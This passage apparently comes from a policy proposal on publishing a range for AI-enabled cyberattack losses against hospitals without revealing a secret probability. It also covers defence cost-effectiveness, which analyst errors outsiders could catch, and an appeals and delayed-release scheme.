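The agency cannot publish the exact result at first, because readers could divide it by $50 million to get the secret probability. From the range, readers can learn only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8. This still helps attackers a little, but far less than knowing the reason for the number would.

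Hospitals can use the range without narrowing it. A defence that costs $5 million a year and halves the number of successful attacks saves between $12.5 million and $20 million, so it is worth buying even at the low end of the range.

Outsiders could catch only some mistakes. If an analyst had typed 0.06 instead of 0.6, the model would have put the loss at $3 million, far below the $20 million without AI, and any reader would ask why. But if the analyst had typed 0.75, the result would have been $37.5 million, which is inside the published range, so only a reviewer with access to the parameters could notice the error.

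A committee with one member each from the agency, the hospitals and a scientific academy would decide on applications within 30 days. Three other people, none of them employed by the agency, would hear appeals within two weeks. If the hospitals were slow to install the repair, everything marked for later release would become public after 15 months unless the appeal panel granted an extension. Each extension could last up to three months, and the panel would have to publish its vote. Hospitals could request a longer delay, and researchers could request an earlier release.

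Part of the plan would fail if the agency classified the restricted parts, because foreign researchers could no longer review them and the appeal panel could not overrule the classification. Contracts and an enclave would protect the material less strictly but keep those reviewers involved. If a hospital in Jakarta runs the same server program, the manufacturer should send it the patch on the same day as hospitals in Chicago.
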